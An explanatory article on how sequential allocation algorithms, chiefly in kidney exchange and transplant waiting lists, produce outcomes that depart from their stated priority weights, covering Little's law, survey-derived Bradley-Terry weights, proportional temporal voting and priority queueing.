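# How sequential allocation makes an algorithm's outcomes depart from its stated priorities

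## How algorithms hand out scarce things over time

Sequential allocation means handing out a scarce good one decision at a time, to people who arrive at different moments, without knowing who or what will arrive next. Transplant organs are the best-studied case, but lenders, housing offices and computer schedulers face similar problems. Algorithms now make many of these decisions. The people responsible for them set priorities in advance as numbers, such as points for being a child or for each day of waiting. What each group receives over the years also depends on many other factors, so outcomes can depart from the stated priorities even when the software works exactly as designed.

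People who need a scarce resource arrive more or less at random and join a pool, which consists of everyone who is waiting and eligible at a given moment. From time to time, a resource that some of them can use, such as a kidney, becomes available. Some people leave unserved because they die, become too ill to benefit or find help elsewhere. Each candidate has a priority weight, a number for how much one person's or group's claim counts against another's when a decision is made. A selection rule then uses the weights to choose who gets the resource. The same weights can give candidates very different chances under different rules. A candidate with 101 points always beats a candidate with 100 if the highest score wins, but the two have nearly even chances in a weighted lottery.

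In *Dynamic Matching Market Design*, Akbarpour, Li and Oveis Gharan (2014) model a pool of people who need partners and are otherwise identical. People arrive at random at some average rate and stay for a random length of time, and any two of them have the same small chance of being able to trade. Those who leave without a partner "perish", which the economists use as a technical term, though they acknowledge its grim meaning in kidney exchange. The planner can see the current pool but knows only the probabilities of what will happen next. Even in this simple model, the pool depends partly on the algorithm's earlier decisions, because the people it has already matched are gone.

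### Kidney exchange

Many people with kidney failure have a relative or friend who is willing to give them a kidney but cannot, because the patient's body would reject it. According to Barkel, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange*, around 40% of living donors are incompatible with their intended recipient.

Blood type is one obstacle to a kidney transplant. A donor's blood may carry the A antigen, the B antigen, both (type AB) or neither (type O), and a patient cannot take a kidney from a donor with an antigen that the patient lacks. So an O donor can give to patients of any blood type, but an O patient can receive only from an O donor. An AB patient can receive from donors of any blood type. Tissue type is another obstacle, because the patient must have no antibodies against certain proteins that the donor carries.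 Doctors call a patient with many such antibodies highly sensitised, and some of these patients are compatible with almost no donors.

Kidney exchange gets round both obstacles by letting incompatible patient-donor pairs swap donors. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) give a small example in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. Suppose the pool holds four pairs, written with the patient's blood type first: AB-O, O-A, A-AB and O-AB. The first three can form a cycle of three transplants, in which the O donor gives to the O-A patient, the A donor to the A-AB patient, and the AB donor to the AB-O patient. Alternatively, AB-O and O-AB can swap directly, for two transplants. An algorithm that puts the number of transplants first will choose the three-way cycle and leave the O-AB patient waiting, however high that patient's weight.

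Surgeons normally perform all the operations in a cycle at once, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. A cycle of three pairs therefore needs six operating rooms, and most programmes don't allow longer cycles. A chain is easier to arrange. It begins with a donor who has no particular recipient in mind and gives to the patient in one pair. That patient's donor then gives to the patient in the next pair, and so on. Each pair receives a kidney before giving one, so the operations can take place weeks apart.

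Ashlagi and Roth (2021) explain in *Kidney Exchange* why the pool contains disproportionately many hard-to-match pairs, which are compatible with few of the partners that arrive. An O patient with an A donor always needs an exchange to get a kidney from an O donor. But O donors with A patients rarely enter the pool, because they can usually give to their own patients directly. Pairs with a highly sensitised patient are also hard to match. Hard-to-match pairs accumulate, while easy-to-match pairs leave quickly. Some hospitals worsen this imbalance by arranging the easy swaps among their own patients and sending only the remaining pairs to the shared programme.

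*Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019) includes the points table for the kidney exchange programme of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for sharing organs in the United States. Every possible match starts with 100 points. It gets 100 more if the patient registered before the age of 18, 150 if the patient once donated an organ, and 500 if the patient's own donor has type AB blood. Points for sensitisation range from zero, for patients whose antibodies rule out fewer than a fifth of donors, to 2,000, for those whose antibodies rule out practically all donors. Waiting adds 0.07 points a day, so a patient would have to wait about 78 years to accumulate 2,000 points. Waiting time therefore does little more than separate patients who are otherwise alike.

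OPTN selects the set of exchanges with the highest total points. Because the total covers the whole set, a patient with few points can still receive a kidney by completing a high-scoring cycle. Other countries rely less on such weights. According to Barkel and colleagues, Spain's programme first maximises the number of transplants, then separate exchanges, then fallback links in case a match fails, and only then uses weights. Ashlagi and Roth add that most programmes choose their weights ad hoc and then largely leave them unchanged.

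### The deceased-donor waiting list

Patients on a waiting list for organs from people who have died bring no donor with them, so the organs come from outside the list. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) describe this process for hearts in *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation*. Each donor heart arrives with a blood type, a medical record and a location, and the candidates for it are the compatible patients on the list at that moment. The policy must immediately and irrevocably assign the heart to one of them or discard it, because nobody can store a heart until a better recipient comes along. Meanwhile, new patients join the list, and others deteriorate, die or leave it.

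The United States sorts heart transplant candidates into six tiers of urgency. A proposed replacement, already used for lungs, would rank candidates for a donated organ by a composite allocation score, which is a weighted sum of attributes such as medical urgency and geography.

One such system, the kidney transplant list, added 49,249 adults in 2024, according to Lentine, Smith and colleagues in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*. In the same year, 3,743 left the list because they had died and 4,901 because they had become too sick for a transplant. Of the patients who joined between 2019 and 2021, 32.4% had received a kidney from a deceased donor three years later and 12.9% from a living donor. Another 6.7% had died, 19.8% had left the list for other reasons, and 28.2% were still waiting.

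### Little's law

One identity ties these quantities together. In a steady state, the condition in which the pool's average size and mix no longer change, the average number of people in the pool (L) equals the average rate at which they arrive (λ) multiplied by the average time they spend there (W):

L = λW

*Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) uses the example of a maternity ward. If five mothers arrive each day and stay an average of 2.5 days, the ward holds an average of 5 × 2.5 = 12.5 mothers.

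Little's law holds because each person waiting in a queue adds to both the number of people in it and the total time waited. Dividing that total by the length of the period gives the average number of people in the queue, and dividing it by the number of arrivals gives the average wait. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, points out that the proof makes no assumption about the order of service, so the law holds for first come first served, random choice and strict priority.

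The law also holds for each class of people separately, which is the version that matters for priorities. If a group arrives at a steady rate and a higher weight halves the average time its members wait, the average number of them in the pool also halves. The weight therefore changes the pool it is later applied to. But the law applies however people leave the pool, so a short average stay can mean that a group's members die quickly rather than that they have priority.

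### What a weight can reach

A priority weight affects an allocation only when the parties it compares are in the pool at the same time. In computing, for example, several jobs may share one processor. *Stationary Performance Analysis of Grishechkin Processor-Sharing Queues* (2021) gives the formula for a scheme, first studied by Kleinrock, in which each job's share of the processor is its own weight divided by the total weight of all the jobs present. A job of weight 2 gets two-thirds of the processor when it runs beside one job of weight 1, and one-fifth when it runs beside eight such jobs. When it runs alone, it gets the whole processor, whether its weight is 2 or 200. Its share is always twice that of any weight-1 job running beside it, but the size of that share depends on which other jobs are present.

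In a weighted lottery for an organ, the same fraction gives each eligible candidate's chance of winning, and a patient competes only with others who could use that particular organ. Akbarpour and colleagues note that two people who could have traded may never be in the pool together, because one of them found a partner earlier. A weight cannot pair those two, and it cannot create a match. The largest number in OPTN's table is 1,000,000 points, for a patient whose own donor gave a kidney but who was left without one. Those points apply only to possible matches, so they have no effect in a round with no compatible donor.

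### Measuring realized priority

Realized priority is the advantage a group actually gets over time. It is usually expressed as a ratio, such as the share of one group that is eventually served divided by the same share for another. But several measures are reasonable, and they may give different results.

In this invented example, 100 patients from group X and 200 from group Y join a waiting list each year, and 150 kidneys are available. A weighted lottery gives X patients twice the weight of Y patients, but X patients can use fewer of the kidneys. In a typical year, 60 X patients receive a kidney, 30 die and 10 leave the list for other reasons. Among Y patients, 90 receive a kidney, 40 die and 70 leave for other reasons.

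| Measure | Group X (weight 2) | Group Y (weight 1) | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds at one decision, one eligible patient from each group | 2 | 1 | X |
| Share of the kidneys | 40% | 60% | Y |
| Share of arrivals eventually served | 60% | 45% | X |
| Average time in the pool | 18 months | 12 months | Y |
| Share of arrivals who die waiting | 30% | 20% | Y |

The stated advantage of 2 to 1 shrinks to 1.33 to 1 in the share eventually served, and becomes a disadvantage in waiting time and deaths. By Little's law, an average of 150 X patients and 200 Y patients are waiting at any time. Dividing each group's deaths by its average number waiting gives the same rate for both, 20 deaths a year per 100 people waiting. More X patients die because they wait longer, not because they are frailer.

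The share of kidneys is the hardest figure to interpret, since it means little without a baseline. X patients get 40% of the kidneys, which looks like favour compared with their 33% share of arrivals but like neglect compared with their 43% share of the pool.

Real statistics also depend on what is counted. Lentine and colleagues report that Black patients made up 30.5% of the adult kidney list at the end of 2024. They were 36.4% of that year's recipients of deceased-donor kidneys but 13.0% of recipients of living-donor kidneys, so whether their share of transplants exceeds their share of the list depends on which kidneys are counted. Patients with type AB blood received deceased-donor kidneys at a rate of 43.7 per 100 patient-years, against 19.4 for type O. In the annual report, waiting time starts when a patient joins the list, while allocation policy can also count time on dialysis before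 that.

In kidney exchange, a match selected by the algorithm is only a proposal. Before 2015 the US national programme identified 2,246 potential transplants, of which 172 took place, according to Ashlagi and Roth. Hospitals decline offers, and a final laboratory test may show that the patient would reject the kidney. In two American programmes that test ruled out more than 35% of proposed matches for very highly sensitised patients and around 10% for others. Measuring priority by counting selections will therefore overstate what sensitised patients get.

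### Where the gap comes from, and when it is a fault

Three things make realized priority differ from the weights. Pool composition, the mix of groups waiting, determines how many rivals each candidate faces and of what kind, and past decisions partly shape it. Timing, both how often the algorithm decides and whether it lets arrivals accumulate first, determines who is present together and who has already gone. Myopic choice, picking the best option for the present decision and ignoring later decisions, can give an organ to someone who could have used the next one while a patient with no other prospect goes without.

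A gap between an algorithm's outcomes and its stated priorities is not always a fault, because the priorities may have been meant only for single decisions. A person who thinks an X patient should have twice a Y patient's chance at this kidney has not said what fraction of X patients should have a transplant within five years. Freedman and colleagues drew their weights from a survey about giving one kidney to one of two patients. Because the respondents had never compared different numbers of patients, the researchers thought it inappropriate to let the weights settle such trade-offs and used them only to break ties between equally large sets of transplants.

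The stated purpose of OPTN's points, by contrast, is to make difficult-to-match candidates more likely to find a match, which concerns outcomes over many rounds. If those candidates still fail to find matches, the points have failed, even if every round follows the table exactly.

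## Turning moral judgments into weights and a selection rule

Committees choose the weights in most kidney exchanges. Freedman and colleagues asked the public instead and simulated the effects of the resulting weights. They recruited respondents on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and advise against using the numbers in a real programme. The study is still useful because it traces moral opinions from a questionnaire to simulated transplants.

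### Asking people whom to prefer

In a first survey, 100 people read a short description of the kidney waiting list. Each named four attributes of patients that a policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. Health problems that people tend to see as within a patient's control, such as those from diet or drug use, came second (53 to 5), and other health problems unrelated to the kidneys came third (44 to 9). Having dependants came fourth with far fewer mentions (18 to 5), so the researchers kept the first three.

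People answer an open question like this with what comes to mind. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably led more people to mention it. Only 13 answers mentioned a criminal record, and the researchers accept that more people might have wanted to take it into account if asked directly.

For a second survey, the researchers gave each attribute two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These values produced eight profiles. A new group of 289 people saw all 28 possible pairs and chose which patient in each pair should get a single kidney. The profile of the young, otherwise healthy, light-drinking patient was chosen in 94.0% of the pairs that included it, and the profile with all three drawbacks was chosen in 6.4%.

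### From choices to scores

To turn these 8,092 choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Every profile i has a positive score pᵢ, and the probability that a randomly chosen respondent prefers i to j is

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Suppose 100 people compare each pair of three patients, a, b and c. They prefer a to b 63 times, a to c 72 times and b to c 58 times. The best-fitting scores are 1.00 for a, 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c, which predict counts of 64, 71 and 59. The fit is not exact because only the ratios between scores matter, so the model has two free numbers to match three observed fractions.

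The table gives the scores for the eight real profiles, with a second set of weights that the researchers tried later.

| Rank | Age | Drinking | Skin cancer | Bradley-Terry score | Near-equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Rare | No | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 30 | Rare | In remission | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 30 | Frequent | No | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 70 | Rare | No | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 30 | Frequent | In remission | 0.036 | 0.996 |
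| 6 | 70 | Rare | In remission | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 7 | 70 | Frequent | No | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| 8 | 70 | Frequent | In remission | 0.003 | 0.993 |

The scores measure how many people agree, not how strongly they feel. The first two scores, 1 and 0.236, mean that about 81% of respondents would pick the rank 1 patient over the rank 2 patient, not that the rank 1 patient's claim is four times as strong. If every respondent thought that claim was very slightly stronger, they would all pick the rank 1 patient, and the ratio would be enormous. The researchers similarly say that the ideal weights should presumably rise with the scores but need not be proportional to them.

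They also fitted a version of the model that scores the three attributes separately. The published table almost certainly lists this version's scores in the wrong order, which makes it appear to rank heavy drinkers above cancer patients, the reverse of the order above. In such a model, the score for two drawbacks together is the product of the scores for each one alone. Here that product is 0.132 × 0.291 = 0.038, but the table prints 0.038 beside a patient who has neither of those drawbacks. If the scores are instead matched to the profiles in order of ID number, the products are correct and both versions rank all eight profiles identically. The ranking matters because it almost entirely determines the algorithm's outcomes.

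### Using the scores only to break ties

The matching algorithm solves two integer programs, which are optimisation problems whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Each possible cycle of exchanges has its own unknown, x, which equals 1 if the algorithm selects the cycle and 0 if it does not. No pair may appear in more than one selected cycle.

1. The first program counts every patient equally and finds Q, the largest number of patients that any allowed set of cycles can serve.
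2. The second program maximises the sum, over all cycles, of x times the total score of the patients in the cycle. It has one extra constraint, which is that the selected cycles must serve at least Q patients.

The scores therefore choose among the largest matchings and can never make a matching smaller.

Freedman and colleagues tested this in a simulated exchange. Each day some pairs joined, some left, and the algorithm ran on those that remained. Half of the selected matches then fell through, to imitate the last-minute failures of real programmes. Over 20 runs of five simulated years, about 61.7% of pairs found a match, with or without the scores. That rate was roughly the same for every profile when the algorithm ignored the scores, but when it used them, rank 1 patients found a match nearly twice as often as rank 8 patients.

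That is a small advantage for a score about 360 times as high. The results hardly changed when the researchers replaced the scores with the near-equal weights in the table, which run from 1 down to 0.993, or with other sets of weights in the same order.

The reason is that most ties are between equally large matchings that differ in only one patient. The matching with the higher-scoring patient then wins, whether the gap is 0.9 or 0.001. The size of the gap can matter only when the matchings differ in two or more patients. Suppose one matching includes patients of ranks 1 and 8, and the other includes patients of ranks 2 and 3 instead. The first has the higher total under the Bradley-Terry scores, by 1.003 to 0.339, but the second has the higher total under the near-equal weights, by 1.997 to 1.993. Such cases must have been rare in the simulations or roughly cancelled out.

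Nearly all of the effect was on pairs with hard-to-match blood types, meaning an O patient, an AB donor or both. Among these pairs, using the scores made patients with high scores much more likely to be matched and patients with low scores much less likely. Other pairs found matches at about the same high rate under both algorithms.

This also follows from how ties arise. When an A patient with an O donor joins the pool, several O patients with A donors may already be waiting, and a swap with any of them would match two patients. The scores then determine which O patient gets the kidney. Tie-breaking seldom affects whether an easy-to-match pair is matched, because leaving it out would usually make the matching smaller.

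Easy-to-match pairs also reduce the overall advantage of high-ranked patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the patients in every profile are easy to match, and that 90% of those find a partner whatever their score. In the other half, 75% of rank 1 patients and 15% of rank 8 patients find one. The advantage is 5 to 1 among hard-to-match patients, but overall it is 82.5% to 52.5%, or about 1.6 to 1. Respondents' judgments therefore hardly affect the chances of a 70-year-old heavy drinker with an easy-to-match blood type, but greatly reduce the chances of one with a hard-to-match type, even though no respondent was asked about blood type.

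### What each rule does with the size of a weight

Tie-breaking is an unusually cautious way to use weights. Two common alternatives are to pick the option with the highest total score and to hold a weighted lottery, in which each option's chance is proportional to its score. The next table applies all three rules to the same patients.

| Who competes | Weights used | Tie-breaking | Highest total score | Weighted lottery |
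|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rank 1 patient or one rank 2 patient | Bradley-Terry | Rank 1 | Rank 1 | Rank 1 wins 81% of the time |
| One rank 1 patient or one rank 2 patient | Near-equal | Rank 1 | Rank 1 | Rank 1 wins 50% of the time |
| One rank 1 patient or two rank 2 patients | Bradley-Terry | The two | The one | The one wins 68% of the time |
| One rank 1 patient or two rank 2 patients | Near-equal | The two | The two | The one wins 33% of the time |

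When the rule selects the option with the highest total weight, the weights determine how many patients of one rank count as much as one patient of another. With the Bradley-Terry scores, one rank 1 patient outweighs four rank 2 patients, or 360 patients of rank 8. The survey included no questions about such trade-offs, so the researchers used the scores only to break ties.

When patients compete individually for a single organ, the one with the highest score is selected without adding scores across patients, and a weight's size matters only relative to the other terms in the score. The US liver score, for example, ranks patients by urgency on a scale from 6 to 40, using mainly blood tests. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* (Dale, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the version introduced in 2023 gives women an extra 1.33 points, partly because lower muscle mass had been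 reducing their scores. Those points can move a woman ahead of a man who would otherwise have been one point above her, but not ahead of a man who is still five points above, so their effect depends on how close the candidates' scores are. The composite allocation score for lungs raises the same issue.

A weighted lottery is the only one of the three rules that uses the full size of every weight at every decision. It also suits Bradley-Terry scores well, because the model and the lottery use the same formula. If 81% of respondents would choose the rank 1 patient over the rank 2 patient, the lottery gives the rank 1 patient an 81% chance. But roughly one time in five, the kidney goes to the patient most people ranked lower.

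### When the people behind the weights disagree

A single set of scores obscures disagreement among the public. Suppose that 100 kidneys become available one at a time, and each could go to a younger or an older patient. If 60% of the public would always choose the younger patient and 40% would always choose the older one, the Bradley-Terry scores are 1 for younger patients and 0.67 for older ones. Whether each kidney goes to the patient with the higher score or the public decides each time by majority vote, all 100 go to younger patients, just as they would if only 1% of the public favored older ones.

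Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, tried to represent such disagreement using the same survey answers. The method, taken from economists' models of consumer demand, assumes that each person has their own weights for youth, light drinking and the absence of cancer, and that these weights follow a bell-shaped distribution across the population. Freedman estimated the average weights and how they vary together. Each time a pair joined the simulated exchange, the algorithm drew new weights from this distribution and used them to score every patient to whom that pair's donor could give. The weights represented the views of a random member of the public rather than the donor's own. As before, the scores only broke ties between the largest matchings.

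Freedman judged the result by where each recipient's profile stood in the sampled ranking, from 1 (best) to 8. Over 50 runs of five years, the median of the average ranks was 3.24 with sampled weights, 3.66 with a single set of scores, and 4.06 when the algorithm ignored profiles. All three algorithms matched about 62% of patients.

The winning algorithm's first place is not surprising, because it was the only one designed to satisfy the sampled rankings used in the test. The improvement was about as large as the gain from using the survey at all, and it did not reduce the total number of transplants. Rank 1 patients were almost always matched under a single set of scores, whereas sampled weights put each profile's chances between those under the single set and those under equal treatment.

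### Giving each opinion its share over time

Random sampling gives a minority its share only on average. If a 60/40 lottery settles each decision, the minority can expect 40 wins in 100, give or take about five. Over five decisions, it has an 8% chance of winning none. A rule that takes earlier decisions into account can keep the minority closer to its share. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) gives the example of five friends who have dinner together every week, three of whom prefer French food and two Indian. If they decided by majority vote, they would go to a French restaurant every time.

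One of Lackner's remedies is to divide each voter's initial weight of 1 by one more than the number of past decisions the voter liked. French food wins the first vote by 3 to 2. Its supporters then have a weight of ½ each, so Indian food wins the second vote by 2 to 1.5. French food wins the third by 1.5 to 1. The fourth is a tie, and whichever cuisine loses the tiebreak wins the fifth, so the friends eat French food three times and Indian food twice. With 60 voters against 40, the same rule splits 100 decisions exactly 60 to 40.

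Some rules that favour past losers are not proportional. Of the eight rules that Lackner compared, four, including plain voting, are not proportional even when preferences never change. In simulations with 20 voters and 20 decisions, most of the rules that take past decisions into account did better than random serial dictatorship, in which voters narrow down the options in a random order. Random serial dictatorship resembles drawing a random citizen's preferences, as in the second kidney study. It becomes proportional in the long run, so its weaker performance in the simulations matters less for a national exchange with thousands of matches than for a small programme.

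In real disagreements, unlike in the restaurant example, people who agree about one case may disagree about the next. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) propose that a group that makes up a fraction α of the voters and agrees in a fraction β of the decisions can reasonably demand to be happy with at least a fraction α × β of all decisions, rounded down to a whole number. For example, if a quarter of the voters agree in 12 out of 20 decisions, they should be happy with at least three of the 20.

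One rule that meets this standard is Sequential Phragmén, named after a nineteenth-century proposal for Swedish elections. Each decision creates one unit of "load", which is divided among the people who approve of the chosen option. The rule picks the option that keeps the highest total load on any one person as low as possible. It doesn't require information about future decisions, which is essential when nobody knows which patient will arrive next. But its guarantee counts a group as satisfied with a decision if any one member approves, and that member can differ from one decision to the next. In one example, six of ten voters agree on an option in all ten rounds, yet each of them approves of only five outcomes. Rules with stronger guarantees require the number of decisions in advance, or even everyone's future preferences.

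Chandak and colleagues also tested whether pooling people's answers already produces a compromise. They used the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should hit. They trained one model of preferences for each of 197 countries, and a combined model on an equal number of answers from every country. They then compared the models on 100 decisions chosen to divide the countries, because randomly chosen ones produced little disagreement. The combined model made the same choice as a simple vote among the country models 84% of the time, and it left countries' satisfaction much more unequal than the proportional rules did. Pooling therefore acted much like majority rule on divisive cases, though it did little harm where people mostly agreed.

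Most of this work assumes that voters approve or disapprove of each option. A ranking, like those implied by the kidney survey, doesn't show where approval stops. In *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences*, Hazon, Schmerler and Teh (2026) ask for outcomes that are proportional wherever one draws that line. If the line may differ from voter to voter, no rule can guarantee even the weakest standard of proportionality. A more modest standard protects groups whose members all rank the same set of options above the rest. A rule that doesn't know the future can meet this standard for groups that do so in every round, but not for groups that do so only in some rounds.

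Proportionality can also reduce the total number of approvals. In the 60/40 example with 100 voters, majority rule produces 6,000 approvals over 100 decisions, and a proportional split produces 60 × 60 + 40 × 40 = 5,200. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) studies how large this loss can become. If each sufficiently large group only has to get its way once, the loss shrinks towards zero as decisions accumulate. If larger groups must get their way proportionally more often, a substantial loss can persist over many decisions.

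### Can fixed weights be proportional?

Rules that depend on past decisions are awkward for a public programme, which usually publishes one table of points and applies it to everyone. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) showed that averaging people's weights, the obvious way to build such a table from conflicting opinions, lets a minority decide less than its proportional share of disputed cases. The shortfall grows as the two groups' opinions diverge. If people strategically exaggerate their preferences, the majority wins every dispute whenever the process reaches a stable outcome.

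In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) found a fixed set of weights that avoids this. They treat each person's weights as an arrow with one dimension per attribute. If cases are spread evenly in all directions, two people agree on a fraction 1 − θ/180° of comparisons, where θ is the angle between their arrows. An ordinary average minimises squared distances between the tips of the arrows, while the "angular mean" minimises squared angles instead. They proved that the angular mean agrees with every group at least in proportion to the group's size.

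In the 60/40 example, suppose the majority wants younger patients first, the minority wants older patients first, and neither cares how far a patient lives from the hospital. The average of their weights still favours younger patients, so it reproduces the majority's ranking every time. The angular mean lies 72° from the majority's arrow and 108° from the minority's, so it agrees with the majority 60% of the time and the minority 40%. But an arrow in that position gives distance about three times as much weight as age. It is proportional because it decides most cases on distance, which then serves as a hidden lottery and is less honest than an open one.

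Opinions in practice are rarely so opposed. Baharav and colleagues also used data on the kidney preferences of 404 people, and the ordinary average and the angular mean differed by about one degree. The two methods diverged only when the researchers kept just the two attributes that divided people most. The ordinary average then gave the worst-served person 0.3 times their proportional share of agreement, and the angular mean gave them 3.3 times. One person's share among 404 is about 0.25% of comparisons, so even 3.3 times that is under 1%, far less than the 50% agreement that coin tosses would give everyone.

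### Whose share is it?

All these guarantees protect people with opinions about patients, not the patients themselves. A rule that depends on past votes may treat two identical patients differently because of earlier decisions about other patients. Some opinions may also deserve no share of the decisions. Lackner warns that the case for including every minority may not hold for high-stakes political decisions, especially where some views are extreme and harmful. The kidney study partly addressed this problem at the start by leaving out attributes, such as race, that most respondents thought a policy should ignore.

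The voting models also assume that the options at each decision don't depend on earlier decisions. On a waiting list, an older patient who is passed over for one kidney may still be waiting when the next arrives, perhaps with no younger rival. So the minority gets nothing in 100 decisions only if a younger patient who can use the kidney is waiting every time.

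## Working out what the waiting pool does to the weights

Someone who loses a lottery for a kidney usually stays in the pool for the next one, while the winner leaves. Members of a group with a high weight therefore leave the pool faster than members of other groups. This makes the group's advantage over the years smaller than its advantage in a single draw, and how much smaller depends mainly on how scarce the resource is.

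### Two groups and one lottery

In this invented example, 100 people from group A and 100 from group B join a pool each year. Units of a resource arrive one at a time, and anyone can use any unit. Each unit goes to the winner of a lottery in which an A member has twice the weight of a B member. Each person who has not won leaves at a rate of 1 per year, so someone who never won would stay for a year on average.

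Let c be the yearly rate at which a B member wins. An A member then wins at a rate of 2c. Anyone's stay ends either by winning or by leaving without a unit, and the chance that winning comes first is its rate divided by the sum of the two rates. The shares of the two groups that eventually get a unit are therefore

A: 2c / (2c + 1)

B: c / (c + 1)

The value of c depends on the supply. In a steady state, the number of units that arrive each year equals the number of people who receive one:

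supply = 100 × 2c / (2c + 1) + 100 × c / (c + 1)

If c is 1, for example, two-thirds of A and half of B get a unit, which takes about 117 units a year. The realized ratio is 67% to 50%, or 1.33. The table gives results for this supply, two others, and a case in which A's arrivals triple. The pool sizes come from Little's law.

| Units a year | A waiting | B waiting | A served | B served | Ratio of shares, A to B | Ratio of average stays, B to A |
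|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 83 | 91 | 17% | 9% | 1.83 | 1.09 |
| 117 | 33 | 50 | 67% | 50% | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 169 | 11 | 20 | 89% | 80% | 1.11 | 1.80 |
| 117, with 300 A arrivals | 203 | 81 | 32% | 19% | 1.68 | 1.19 |

In every row, the last two ratios multiply to 2, apart from rounding. This is because the chance of eventually winning equals the yearly rate of winning multiplied by the average number of years in the pool. A members always win at twice the rate, so whatever they save in waiting time comes out of their advantage in the share served. (This is exact only if the pool's size hardly fluctuates, which is a fair approximation once it contains a few dozen people.)

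When units are scarce, most people in both groups leave without one, and almost all of the effect of A's weight is to raise its members' chance of getting a unit. When units are plentiful, most people get one, and A's weight mainly shortens its members' wait. A ratio of 1.11 in the shares served therefore doesn't mean the lottery has stopped favouring A. But a committee that wants a particular ratio would have to solve the formulas for a new weight whenever the supply changed.

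Tripling A's arrivals makes the units scarcer, so the ratio of shares rises from 1.33 to 1.68. An A member's chance of getting a unit falls from 67% to about 32%, with no change in the weights or the supply. Anyone who monitored only the ratio might mistakenly conclude that A's priority had become stronger.

The rate at which people leave the pool also matters. Suppose A members are frailer and leave at a rate of 2 a year instead of 1. The share of A that gets a unit is then 2c / (2c + 2), which equals B's share, c / (c + 1), whatever the supply. The double weight exactly offsets the shorter time A members have to win a unit. Many allocation systems give the highest priority to the patients who will die soonest, and part of that priority only offsets their shorter time in the pool.

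The selection rule makes a larger difference than any of these changes. If the highest weight always won, instead of only having better odds, 117 units a year would serve about 96% of A and 21% of B.

### Queues in which everyone gets served

Most of queueing theory concerns systems in which customers wait until they are served. A server, such as a clerk or a computer processor, spends some time on each customer. The load is the arrival rate multiplied by the average service time, which equals the fraction of time the server is busy. It has to stay below 100%, or the queue would grow forever. Since every customer eventually gets served, priority can affect only how long they wait.

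The computer scientist Leonard Kleinrock found that priority cannot reduce waiting overall, in a specific sense. Gupta, Hemachandra and Venkateswaran (2018), in *Some parametrized dynamic priority policies for 2-class M/G/1 queues*, state this conservation law for any number of classes. For two it is

ρ₁w₁ + ρ₂w₂ = ρW₀ / (1 − ρ)

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the loads from the two classes, ρ is their sum, and w₁ and w₂ are the classes' average waits before service begins. W₀ is the average time a new arrival must wait for the server to finish its current customer. None of the quantities on the right depends on the order of service, so shortening one class's average wait must lengthen the other's. The law holds only if the server never sits idle while someone is waiting, never interrupts a customer to start on another, and does not know in advance how long each customer will take.

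The loads in the formula determine how much longer other people wait when one class gets priority. If both classes have the same load, cutting an hour from one class's average wait adds an hour to the other's. If the favoured class has a tenth of the other's load, the same cut adds only six minutes. Giving priority to a small group therefore adds little to everyone else's wait, but it adds more as the group grows.

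On a graph with one class's average wait on each axis, every achievable combination lies on a straight line segment. At each end, one class has strict priority, meaning the server always takes a waiting member of that class first. Gupta and colleagues proved that a weighted lottery can reach every point between the ends with suitable weights. A lottery can therefore match the average waits of any other schedule, except those at the two ends, which it can only approach.

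Under strict priority for class 1, the average waits are

w₁ = W₀ / (1 − ρ₁)

w₂ = W₀ / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ))

Dividing the second wait by the first gives a ratio of 1 / (1 − ρ), which depends only on the total load, not on how it is divided between the classes. By contrast, for a lottery with weights of 2 to 1 and two classes with equal loads, Gupta and colleagues' equations reduce to a ratio of (3 − ρ) / (3 − 2ρ), which never exceeds 2.

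| Load | Ratio of waits under strict priority | Ratio of waits under a 2:1 lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 5 | 1.57 |
| 95% | 20 | 1.86 |

At low loads, neither rule has much effect, because customers seldom find anyone else waiting. At high loads, strict priority has an extreme effect. A committee that introduced it when demand was half of capacity, and was satisfied with a ratio of 2, would get a ratio of 20 if demand rose to 95% of capacity.

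These figures assume that everyone is in the right class. *Triage effectiveness*, a paper on emergency departments, applies the strict-priority formula to five levels of urgency. In one illustration, 45% of time-critical patients are placed in the top level and 5% in the lowest, while 5% of other patients are placed in the top level and 45% in the lowest. Suppose a tenth of all patients are time-critical and the load is 90%. With perfect sorting into two levels, the others would wait 10 times as long as the time-critical patients. With the sorting in the illustration, they would wait only about 4.4 times as long, and the 5% of time-critical patients in the lowest level would account for over 40% of the group's total waiting time.

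### Sharing a server by weight

In Kleinrock's processor-sharing scheme, described earlier, jobs don't queue but run side by side, with shares in proportion to their weights. Altman, Avrachenkov and Ayesta, in *A Survey on Discriminatory Processor Sharing*, review what mathematicians know about this arrangement. If class k has weight gₖ and Nₖ jobs present, the class as a whole gets

gₖNₖ / (g₁N₁ + g₂N₂ + …)

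of the processor. A class's share therefore grows with the number of its members present. If low-weight jobs start to accumulate, their combined share rises until they finish as fast as they arrive, which prevents what engineers call starvation. Strict priority has no such correction.

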